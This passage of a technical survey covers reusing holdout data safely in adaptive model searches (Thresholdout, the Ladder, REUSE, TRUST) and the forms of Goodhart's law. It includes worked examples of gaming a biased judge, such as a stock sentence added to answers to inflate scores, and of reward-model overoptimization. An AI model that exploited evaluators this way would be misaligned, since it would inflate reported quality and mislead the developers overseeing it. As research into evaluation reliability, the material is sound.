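Counting bits gives no credit for noise. A noisy score can take very many values, yet reveal almost nothing about any particular test case. Differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists introduced in 2006 to protect the people in a database, measures this directly. Let A be a randomized procedure that takes a sample and publishes something. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one case, and for any set O of possible outputs,

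Pr( A(S) in O ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( A(S′) in O ) + δ

When ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, swapping one test case for another can raise the probability of any published result by at most 10.5%. A positive δ allows a tiny probability of a larger change. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether a given case was in the sample.

Adding noise is the standard way to meet the definition. The average of n scores between 0 and 1 moves by at most 1/n when one case changes. If the host adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale σ, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, the published average is private with ε = 1/(σn) and δ = 0. With 10,000 cases and σ = 0.01, ε is 0.01, and the noise shifts the score up or down by 0.01 on average. This is less than the 0.014 margin that an honest score on 10,000 cases already has.

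Privacy limits overfitting because no single case can have much influence on which candidate is chosen. Suppose a different case had been drawn in place of x, one of the cases in S. If all the host's answers are private, the search would have chosen each candidate with almost the same probability. But x would then be a new case that had no influence on the search. The chosen candidate's expected score on x is therefore almost the same whether or not x was in the sample. This is true of every case in S, so the chosen candidate's expected holdout score is at most e^ε times its expected M, plus δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the average overstatement is at most about 0.01.

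A developer who runs only one search needs a bound on the chance of a large error, as well as on the average error. Dwork and colleagues showed that if a search sees S only through answers with total privacy parameter ε = τ and δ = 0, the chance that the final holdout score exceeds M by τ or more is at most 3 · exp(−τ²n). For a single candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2τ²n). The private search therefore needs roughly twice as many cases for the same confidence, however many adaptive steps it takes, as long as its total privacy parameter stays at τ.

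Whether the total stays there depends on two properties of the definition. Anything that someone computes from a private answer, without looking at the sample again, is just as private as the answer. The host therefore doesn't have to control or even understand how the analyst chooses the next candidate. The other property concerns repetition. Answering k queries on one sample uses up privacy, and the simplest calculation adds up the k values of ε. A sharper theorem, which holds when ε is small, gives a total of about

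√( 2k · ln(1/δ′) ) · ε

where δ′ is an additional small allowance for failure. The total grows with √k because the information that leaks from separate noisy answers partly cancels out.

This is where the square root in the sample size comes from. If each answer has ε = 1/(σn), keeping the total below τ, the error the developer tolerates, takes n of about √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) / (στ) cases. The noise σ has to be of the same order as τ, so, apart from logarithms, n grows like √k / τ², and a hundred times as many queries requires ten times as many cases. Using fresh cases for every query would take a number proportional to k. Because of the barrier near n² queries, an efficient method that has to answer every query of a hostile analyst cannot do much better than √k.

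Dwork and colleagues also showed that limiting the number of bits released and adding noise both bound the same quantity, which they call max-information. If an analysis has max-information of k bits, any mistake that would be rare for a candidate independent of S becomes at most 2^k times as likely. An analysis of 10,000 independent cases with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0 has max-information of at most 2.7 bits, if the developer accepts an additional 5% chance of failure. Max-information adds up over successive steps, so a developer can use noisy answers at one stage and short answers at another and still calculate a guarantee for the whole process.

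### Thresholdout

Many queries do not need an answer from the holdout at all. An analyst usually has a training set as well, and if a candidate scores the same on both sets, the training score is good enough. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout so that the host spends its privacy budget only when the two disagree. The host chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and then proceeds as follows:

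1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout. Compare the difference between them with the noisy threshold, after adding new Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average.
4. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduce B by one, and draw new noise for T.
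5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

In step 3, the analyst learns only that the two averages are close, since she could have computed the training average herself. The comparison includes noise because, with an exact threshold, she could submit queries with slightly different training averages, find the point where the answer changes, and work out the holdout average precisely.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true population average until the analyst has overfitted B times. Overfitting here means submitting a query whose training average is more than τ/2 from the truth. The required holdout size n grows only with the logarithm of the total number of queries, and with B or roughly √B, whichever bound is smaller. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number of overfits stays well below n².

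If an analyst makes 1,000 queries, of which ten overfit, and wants every answer to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees this with a holdout of about 17 million cases. The bound that grows with √B becomes the smaller one only at budgets of tens of thousands of overfits. For a search of ordinary length, counting sequences of answers allows a much smaller holdout. The yes/no version needed about 2,900 cases for the same 1,000 queries and ten overfits, although it returns no scores. Dwork and colleagues do not intend their constants for direct use, and they chose much less noise for their own experiment.

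That experiment imitates a common way of building a classifier. An analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip. The attributes contain no information about the label, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign on both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero on both. Her classifier is a vote of up to 500 of these attributes, those with the strongest training correlations, each voting in the direction of its correlation.

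With an ordinary holdout, her classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, averaged over 100 repetitions. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass her filter by luck alone. Each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, and together their 500 votes favour the right label by about a third of a standard deviation, which makes the majority vote right 63% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the majority-vote attack, but this analyst was following a recipe she might have found in a textbook, and she checked every attribute on held-out data. Cross-validation would not have prevented the error, because it would also have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the result.

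The researchers then repeated the procedure with Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout, with T = 0.04. The accuracy it reported for her classifier was off by no more than about 0.04, which is how far Thresholdout lets results on the two sets differ before it answers from the holdout. In another version, 20 of the 10,000 attributes did carry a weak signal, so the best possible classifier would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier and overfit the holdout essentially not at all. These runs used less noise than the theorem requires, and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise, so they are evidence about one natural analyst who was not trying to break Thresholdout and do not test the guarantee itself.

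### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder has to estimate accurately only the loss of the best submission so far, so it can publish much less. Its one parameter, η, is the smallest improvement that counts. The host computes each submission's loss on the holdout sample. If that loss is lower than the last published one by more than η, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the host publishes the old number again.

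The participant therefore learns something new only when a submission clearly improves on the record. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and each new record lowers the published loss by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η records, however many submissions arrive. A list of when each record occurred and its value describes the whole history of a competition, and takes about (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits after k submissions. The rest of the proof is the union bound over a tree, as before.

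A small η makes the published numbers precise but allows more records, so more information leaks. The best compromise gives an error of order

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

For 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the bound is about 0.16 with 95% confidence when η is set near 0.055. For a million submissions it is 0.19. These margins are wide but hardly depend on the number of submissions, whereas the bound for a million unrestricted one-bit answers would exceed 1, making it useless. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can have an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if participants fix all their submissions in advance. They left open whether a method could close the gap between the two rates.

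In practice it is hard to pick η before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt gave a version without it. A new submission must beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two, measured case by case. They call this test heuristic because it ignores both the adaptive choice of submissions and their number. They tested it with a stronger majority-vote attack, which combines the random lists that set a record. With 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, the error in the final list's published score was no larger than one would expect from the best of k random lists. Each record makes the next one less likely, so an attacker who submits k lists sees only about log k records, too few to combine into a large gain.

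Honest participants lose little under this version of the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the leaderboards of the photo-quality competition, the only changes in the top ten were that sixth and eighth place swapped on the private ranking and fifth to seventh place changed order on the public one. None of the differences was statistically significant.

### REUSE

The Ladder keeps the best published score accurate. A developer running an automated search may instead want a guarantee that every change the search accepts is a real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called REUSE. In each round a proposer, typically a language model, suggests K modified versions of the current system. The host compares each of them with the current system on the same n tasks, which stay fixed for the whole search. It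 hides the scores and single-task results and returns only the promotion decision, which is either "none" or the number of the candidate that becomes the new current system. The proposer can use separate development data freely.

For pass/fail tasks, the host compares the candidate with the current system using a sign test. The host counts the tasks that only the candidate passes (wins) and the tasks that only the current system passes (losses). If the candidate is no better than the current system, each of these tasks is a win with probability at most one half. The p-value is the chance that a fair coin, flipped once for each win or loss, would come up heads at least as often as the candidate won. For 30 wins and 10 losses, it is 0.0011.

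A single test at the usual 5% level would wrongly promote many candidates over a long search, so REUSE divides one error budget α among all the comparisons that could ever take place. Suppose that p promotions have occurred before round t. They could have fallen in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) · K^p possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. Each history fixes the current system and the next K candidates without reference to the sample. Every possible comparison is thus an ordinary valid test, and REUSE gives each one the error allowance

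δ(t, p) = α / ( t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) )

When we add up the allowances over all histories and candidates, the last two factors cancel, leaving α / ( t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) ). The sum of this over all rounds and all numbers of promotions is at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run raises the true M.

The host uses part of each allowance for the sign test and the rest for a lower confidence bound on the size of the improvement. The running total of these bounds is a certified lower bound on how much the system has improved since the start. Auditors can see this total, but the proposer cannot.

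The guarantee relies on assumptions that Sun and colleagues state formally. The sample must be independent of the initial system, the development data and the proposer's randomness, and it may influence the search only through the promotion decisions. An engineer who looks at the scores and adjusts the proposer's instructions violates the second condition, and the host's records would not show it.

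As the run gets longer, protecting all of it against false promotions makes small improvements harder to detect. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the allowance for a comparison in the first round is 0.0016. In round 100, after three promotions, it is about 4 × 10^−16. If the holdout has 10,000 tasks and the current system and a candidate give different results on 5% of them, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about 0.8 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in round 100. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a natural class of rules that promote any candidate that exceeds a threshold, the threshold must grow comparably, or a suitable proposer can eventually force a false promotion.

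The researchers tested REUSE on Covertype, a forest cover dataset, where the task was to distinguish one cover type from six others. Each search lasted 200 rounds. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a machine learning program, such as changes to its model family or settings. The researchers ran 30 searches with different random seeds for each combination of method and reused sample size (2,000 or 10,000 cases). They measured true improvement on a separate set of 50,000 cases and called a promotion false if the new system did no better there than the one it replaced.

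The comparison included several common ways of accepting changes. Best-of-K promotes the candidate with the largest gain on the reused sample. Elite keeps a population of good systems, as Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve does. A PACE-style rule tests every candidate at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni-style rule divides the 5% equally among the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run but does not correct for adaptivity.

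| Rule | True gain, 2,000 cases (points) | False / all promotions, 2,000 cases | True gain, 10,000 cases (points) | False / all promotions, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 75 / 390 | 7.19 | 71 / 426 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 / 429 | 6.85 | 59 / 411 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 4 / 192 | 7.23 | 3 / 243 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 0 / 39 | 6.90 | 0 / 195 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 / 96 | 7.19 | 0 / 177 |

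The promotion totals are approximate because they come from rounded averages per run. Elite with 2,000 cases had the highest rate of false promotions, 20.7%. REUSE made no false promotions at either size, and its final systems were as good as those of best-of-K.

The experiment is weaker evidence for correcting for adaptivity than the fall in the share of false promotions from 20.7% to 0% suggests. The PACE-style rule, which corrects for nothing, cut that share to about 2%, and the Bonferroni-style rule made no false promotions, like REUSE, so most of the benefit came from requiring statistical evidence at all. Best-of-K made 75 false promotions but ended with the same true gain as REUSE, so they did no lasting harm to the final system. With 2,000 cases, the reused sample overstated Best-of-K's total gain by only 0.43 points. Reuse did little damage here, as in Bertran and colleagues' experiments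 with research agents.

REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni-style rule with 2,000 cases (7.02 points against 2.35) is also hard to explain from the error budgets. The Bonferroni-style rule tests each comparison at 0.00003. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates tested per round, REUSE is more lenient than that only in the first few rounds, and after its first promotion it is stricter. Some of the difference probably comes from which candidates reach the test. REUSE also lets a developer pick one candidate per round on development data before consulting the holdout, which removes the factors of K and loosens every threshold.

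A host may not want to hide the scores, because a proposer can do more with detailed feedback. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) lets the proposer use the results of earlier rounds and draws each round's test cases from one reused pool. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that make the system unacceptably worse, so it tolerates some bad updates, whereas REUSE aims for none. On three benchmarks with two language models, 2.78% of the updates TRUST accepted made the system worse, compared with 45.59% under a rule that accepts any higher score.

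Instead of requiring limited feedback, TRUST assumes that reuse inflates the scores of bad candidates by at most an amount the developer chooses in advance. If that amount is too low, the guarantee fails, and the developer cannot detect the failure from the reused pool. A host can enforce REUSE's condition by withholding scores, but no one can enforce a limit on how far a search has adapted to cases whose results it has seen.

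## Which forms of Goodhart's law does a valid holdout prevent?

Methods for reusing a holdout keep M_S(f) close to M(f) during a long search. This guarantee holds for any fixed, bounded scoring rule, including a bad one, because the proofs don't depend on what the rule rewards.

The conditions that make a holdout valid do not guarantee that a candidate's average score M is close to its goal value G. Any rule that scores answers between 0 and 1 can be reversed by replacing each score s with 1 − s. A candidate with M = 0.90 under the original rule has M = 0.10 under the reversed one, while its G is unchanged. Both rules meet the conditions, so a holdout estimates both averages equally well. If the conditions also guaranteed that M lies within 0.1 of G, then G would have to be within 0.1 of both 0.90 and 0.10, which is impossible. Any theorem that ties M to G must therefore assume something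 about the scoring rule itself.

Stricter statistics don't change this. Suppose a developer runs REUSE with the judge from the worked example. The current system is the half-right candidate without the phrase, and the challenger gives the same answers but adds the phrase to a tenth of the wrong ones. On 10,000 tasks the challenger wins about 400 comparisons and loses none, so the sign test gives a p-value of about 10^−120. REUSE promotes the challenger, which is correct by REUSE's own standard because M has risen by 4 points, but accuracy hasn't changed.

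### What selection by holdout score achieves

Suppose that every score in a search is accurate to within τ. Let f_win be the candidate with the highest holdout score, and f_best the candidate with the highest M among those the search tried. Then

M(f_win) ≥ M_S(f_win) − τ ≥ M_S(f_best) − τ ≥ M(f_best) − 2τ

The outer steps follow from the accuracy of the scores, and the middle step holds because f_win has the highest score. So f_win's value of M is within 2τ of the best candidate's. For a thousand candidates prepared in advance and scored on 10,000 cases, τ is 0.023, so the developer loses at most 4.6 points of M by choosing by scores on a sample instead of the whole population.

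A similar bound holds for the goal, but it contains an extra term. Let w be the difference between the largest and the smallest proxy gap among the candidates. If f_goal is the candidate with the highest G, the same steps give

G(f_win) ≥ G(f_goal) − 2τ − w

An error that is equal for all candidates does not increase w and does no harm. In the worked example, w is 0.40, and the developer loses 35 points of accuracy by choosing the half-right candidate over the honest one. Adding test cases shrinks 2τ towards zero but does not change w.

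### The two parts of regressional error

In regressional Goodhart, part of the error comes from the test sample and part from the metric:

M_S(f) = G(f) + persistent error + sampling noise

The proxy gap is the error that persists across test samples, and the sampling gap is the noise from the particular sample drawn. A new sample will probably remove the advantage of a candidate that happened to get easy questions, but if the judge favours formal prose, a candidate that writes formally gets the same bonus on every sample.

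Suppose that candidates' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 and that the persistent error varies by the same amount, is independent of quality and averages zero. For a pass/fail test and candidates that pass about half the cases, the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. If all three follow normal distributions, a candidate that scores x above the average candidate is expected to be better than average by

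x · 0.05² / ( 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.25/n )

This formula divides the lead among the three sources in proportion to their variances. For a lead of 15 points, it gives:

| Test cases | Real advantage (points) | Persistent error (points) | Sampling noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Going from 100 cases to 1,000 adds about two points to the expected real advantage. Any amount of data beyond that adds less than half a point in total, because the rest of the lead is persistent error.

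Selection still helps here. Of a thousand such candidates, the one that scores best on 100 cases beats the average by about 28 points on the metric and about 9.4 points on the goal. With unlimited cases, the best scorer's lead on the metric falls to 23 points, but its lead on the goal rises to 11.5. Selecting directly on the goal would raise that lead to 16.2 points. These figures assume that the candidates don't depend on the sample. An adaptive search breaks this assumption, and methods for reusing a holdout limit the resulting damage only in the noise column.

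A developer who knows these variances can replace the reported lead of 15 points with the expected 7.5. With normal errors this correction doesn't change the ranking, but with other errors it can. Demski and Garrabrant describe a measure that equals the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds, where the true values have a standard deviation of only 1. A reading of 10.3 almost certainly means a true value of 0.3, and a reading of −9.2 almost certainly means 0.8, so the candidate with the lower reading is better. Correcting the readings removes nearly all the noise, but the developer has to know how the errors are distributed, which a holdout does not provide.

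### When selection still helps

In the normal case, each extra point of M brings half a point of G, however strict the selection. This result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For a normal variable, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the average are also at least five above it. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, which is a heavy tail, 51% of the values above 4 are also above 5.

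The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that a candidate can reach a very high M through a high goal value, a large error or some of each. If both have normal tails, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high M most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. If the tails are heavy, it most likely comes from one enormous value and one ordinary value, and the enormous one almost always belongs to the quantity with the heavier tail.

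Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved both halves of this when the goal and the error are independent. They studied how the average goal value of candidates with M above a threshold t behaves as t rises without limit.

- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value also rises without limit.
- If the error has a heavy tail of a regular kind, and the goal's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, the average goal value falls back to what it would be with no selection at all. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

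El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out cases in which the goal has a maximum. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stricter selection raises the average goal value up to a point, after which it stays flat. They call this weak Goodhart. With a heavy-tailed power-law error, the average goal value rises and then falls, so the metric becomes negatively correlated with the goal among the top candidates. They call this strong Goodhart.

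For example, suppose the error always exceeds 0.1 and the chance that it exceeds a larger value x is (0.1/x)³. The average goal value is 0.92 among candidates with M above 1.1, 0.67 among those with M above 2, and 0.51 among those with M above 20, which is almost the same as for a random pick. A candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass, and with a power law, errors that exceed a larger value also exceed it by more on average. Among candidates that pass, those with the lowest goal values therefore tend to have the highest M.

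El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for a bounded goal with a power-law error. If the goal and the metric have a correlation of 0.9 over all candidates, keeping fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins at much stricter selection, and if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the metric becomes nearly perfect among the top candidates.

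As long as the error is independent of the goal, even the worst of these cases is no worse than picking at random. For any fixed error e, a candidate passes if its goal value is at least t − e, and setting a minimum goal value can't lower the average. Since this is true for every e, it is true overall. This helps explain why, according to the post *Constructing Goodhart*, it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimizing something close to the goal does worse than not optimizing.

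A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, so these theorems don't apply directly to a pass rate. But a pass rate can behave similarly if a few candidates have very large errors. Suppose candidates' accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, one candidate in a thousand adds the phrase to every answer, and the rest never use it. Suppose also that there are unlimited test cases, so every M is known exactly.

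| Required M | Candidates that pass | Share of these that use the phrase | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.55 | 16% | 0.6% | 57.6% |
| 0.60 | 2.4% | 4% | 61.4% |
| 0.65 | 0.23% | 43% | 59.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.10% | 97% | 50.6% |

Accuracy improves until the developer keeps about the top 2%, then falls back to the starting level, even though the holdout scores are correct throughout.

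Staying close to a trusted starting point doesn't always prevent this. Developers often train language models to score highly with a reward model while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an output with an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new model that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. One that produces errors above a million in one output per 100,000 gains at least as much, at a divergence of about 0.0003. Training may not find such a model, but the penalty doesn't rule it out.

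### When the error depends on the goal

The results so far assume that the size of the error has nothing to do with how good the candidate is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal value above a high threshold t grows like

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

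With c = 0 and a = b, the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which makes the fraction always positive. They call the outcome benign because the goal keeps rising, even though M and G become uncorrelated among candidates above a very high threshold. Those candidates all have nearly the same M, so M can no longer be used to rank them.

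The formula is the ordinary regression slope, so we can also use it when the error varies more. Suppose the goal has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error has one of 10, and their correlation is −0.6. Then a = 25, b = 100 and c = −30, and the slope is −5/65. Each extra point of M lowers the expected goal by about 0.08 points. As quality rises, the error falls by more on average, so the metric ranks candidates slightly backwards from the start, and more test data would not correct this.

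Even an evaluator that is right on average at every level of quality can mislead a search. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which goal values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except for candidates with goal values between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate can reach a score of M = 5 by being exceptionally good or by being ordinary and lucky, and the second is almost 19,000 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average goal value as selection tightens, but a direct calculation gives 1, because candidates near the top of the noisy range pass most easily. Either way, the average goal value stops improving while M rises without limit. If the noisy candidates were instead those between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

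This kind of noise is persistent error. It comes from variation among candidates and stays with each one however many test cases the developer uses.

When the error also has heavy tails, the harm may be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average error is zero and its variance is the same at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. As selection tightens, the average goal value falls without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly where the goal value is near its minimum of zero, and selection drives the goal value to that minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal value fall faster in this example, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much damage selection does.

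Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The rewards on the chat model's texts were close to normal, and they found only modest gains by searching. Results for the larger reward model on random strings were ambiguous. They did not search the whole space of strings, so they could have missed rare extremes. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that strong optimization against small reward models lowers true quality, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

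### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

If a candidate is independent of the sample, M_S is an average of n independent scores with mean M. How the candidate reached that M doesn't affect the accuracy of the average. Extremal, causal and adversarial failures change which candidates the search finds or how the evaluator's scores relate to quality. They don't change how the test cases are drawn, so the sampling gap stays within the same margin while the proxy gap grows.

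**Extremal.** Suppose a developer studies answers of up to 100 words and finds that quality rises steadily with length. The developer's metric is M = 0.2x, where x is the length in hundreds of words. The true relation is G = 0.2x − 0.0016x⁴, because padding eventually ruins an answer. At 100 words the metric is 0.200 and the goal is 0.198, a difference that would probably go undetected with 10,000 gold labels. A search then raises M by lengthening the answers. The goal peaks at 0.47 at about 315 words and falls to zero at 500 words, where M is 1. Every answer of that length gets full marks, so M_S equals M and the sampling gap is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism model insufficiency.

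**Causal.** Suppose a model knows the subject of a share k of the questions. On those questions it is right 90% of the time and, independently, cites a source 90% of the time. On the others both rates are 10%. The judge passes any answer with a citation. For every model of this kind,

M = G = 0.1 + 0.8k

so the metric is perfect, and a developer who picks among existing models by M will pick the most accurate. Then the developer instructs a model with k = 0.5 to cite a source in every answer. M rises from 0.5 to 1, while G stays at 0.5. Choosing models by their citations worked because knowledge caused both the citations and the correct answers, but the instruction produces citations without knowledge. A holdout score of 1 for the instructed model is accurate, and so were all the scores before the instruction.

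**Adversarial.** A supplier wants its models to advertise its products, though users dislike advertising. Half the models it submits contain advertising, and half have a confident tone, which adds 10 points to the judge's score. If the two traits are unrelated, half of the confident models contain advertising. The supplier can instead give the confident tone only to the models with advertising. Half the submissions still have each trait, but every top scorer now contains advertising. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this pattern under Campbell's law, in which the agent ties its own aim to an error it knows the other party will select for.

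A developer can also exploit the choice of test population, even when every score is accurate. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish this from the problem Blum and Hardt solved. Reusable holdouts prevent a search from fitting a fixed dataset, but a developer can still specialize in the kinds of task the evaluator samples. Suppose that users bring 20 kinds of task equally often and a public benchmark covers five. With the same effort, a developer could gain 5 points on all 20 kinds or 12 points on the five. Specializing raises M by 12 points but G by only 3, even if nobody has seen a test question.

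Truong and colleagues proved that if the evaluator knows only some of the relevant tasks and publishes a fixed selection, there are always cases in which the developer's best response is not the best one for society. They propose testing on tasks drawn at random from a private list, which hides details of the population from the search rather than details of the sample, as Blum and Hardt's method does. In the example, if the developer thinks all 20 kinds of task are equally likely to come up, improving on all of them raises the expected score by 5 points, while specializing raises it by only 3. The private list becomes less effective as repeated tests reveal which tasks it contains, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task.

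Some adversarial attacks target the sampling gap. In the majority-vote attack, for example, the attacker gains by learning about the particular labels in S, and limited feedback defends against this. The guarantee fails if a participant steals the labels, because the search then has information about the sample that did not come through the queries.

Deploying a system can also change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm and a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has shown. The metric used the right starting tastes but underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest metric value scored 61,099 on the metric and 986 on the goal, while the best available goal value was 56,539. The metric and goal values were calculated directly, without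 a test sample, so the whole failure lies in M − G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a simple illustration of what tests on fixed data can miss, and do not claim that it shows how real users behave.

### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. In their account of supervised learning, the goal is average performance on the unknown data distribution (M, in place of G), and the measure is performance on a sample (M_S, in place of M).

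Much of the theory still applies under this substitution. The winner's curse in small selection sets is regressional Goodhart with sampling noise as the error. The candidate that stores the answers to S is an extremal case, because scores on S predict scores on new data for ordinary candidates but not for this one. The majority-vote attack follows the usual Goodhart pattern, raising the measure to 0.71 while the goal stays at 0.50. Some remedies also apply. Developers often stop training a model when its performance on separate data begins to fall, even though its training score is still rising. A developer with occasional gold labels could likewise stop optimizing against a biased judge when performance on those labels begins to fall.

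A developer can detect overfitting by applying the same automatic scoring rule to fresh cases, and the size of the overfitting has a known limit for a given n. Measuring M − G requires scores from a different source, and no general formula gives its maximum size.

A limit on information can reveal overfitting to S but miss an exploit of the judge. A search that fits the accidents of S has to learn many small facts about particular cases, which is why Bertran and colleagues could use short summaries to test for overfitting. An exploit of the judge can be very short, such as "Add the sentence 'I have double-checked this result' to every answer." This fits within their 32-token limit, and a fresh model that follows it will reproduce the gain on any sample. Their test would count the exploit as a genuine improvement, which is correct for M.

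More capacity can have opposite effects on overfitting and on exploitation of a biased judge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that modern neural networks often perform best on new data when they are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, so a bigger model sometimes overfits less. But a stronger search is more likely to find a phrase that a biased judge wrongly rewards.

Overfitting is therefore a case of Goodhart's law in the broad sense that optimizing a measure makes it less reliable. But a guarantee against overfitting covers only errors that come from the sample, and most variants of the law have other causes.

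| Variant | Gap that grows | Does a valid holdout control it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional, from sampling noise | M_S − M | Yes, to within τ | More test cases; limited or noisy feedback |
| Regressional, from persistent error | M − G | No | A metric closer to the goal; corrected estimates; less strict selection where large errors are common |
| Extremal | M − G | No | Gold labels on the kind of candidate the search has reached; limits on how far it may move from familiar ones |
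| Causal | M − G | No | Gold labels before and after a deliberate change; a metric that the change cannot raise by itself |
| Adversarial, through the evaluator or the choice of tasks | M − G | No | Private and changing tasks; gold labels that the other party cannot influence |
| Adversarial, through the sample | M_S − M | Yes, if the attacker learns about S only through queries | Limited feedback; secure storage of the test cases |

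## What happens when systems are optimized against a biased evaluator?

Researchers measure a proxy gap by scoring each candidate twice, once with the evaluator being optimized against and once with a better measure of the goal that the search never uses. Since 2022, several groups have run such experiments, at first with reward models and later with language models as judges. The better measure usually improves less than the evaluator's score, and sometimes it falls while the evaluator's score rises.

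### Optimizing against a learned reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because asking people to check the result at every step would be expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its answers along the way. The average proxy score corresponds to M, and the average gold score to G.

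They optimized by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters. Their measure of the amount of optimization was d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. With the original model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

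best-of-n: G = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: G = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas, α controls the early gain and β controls the later loss, so the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000.

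The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Doubling d quadruples the divergence, so returning to zero would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n therefore rarely gets far past its peak. Reinforcement learning can go further. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall.

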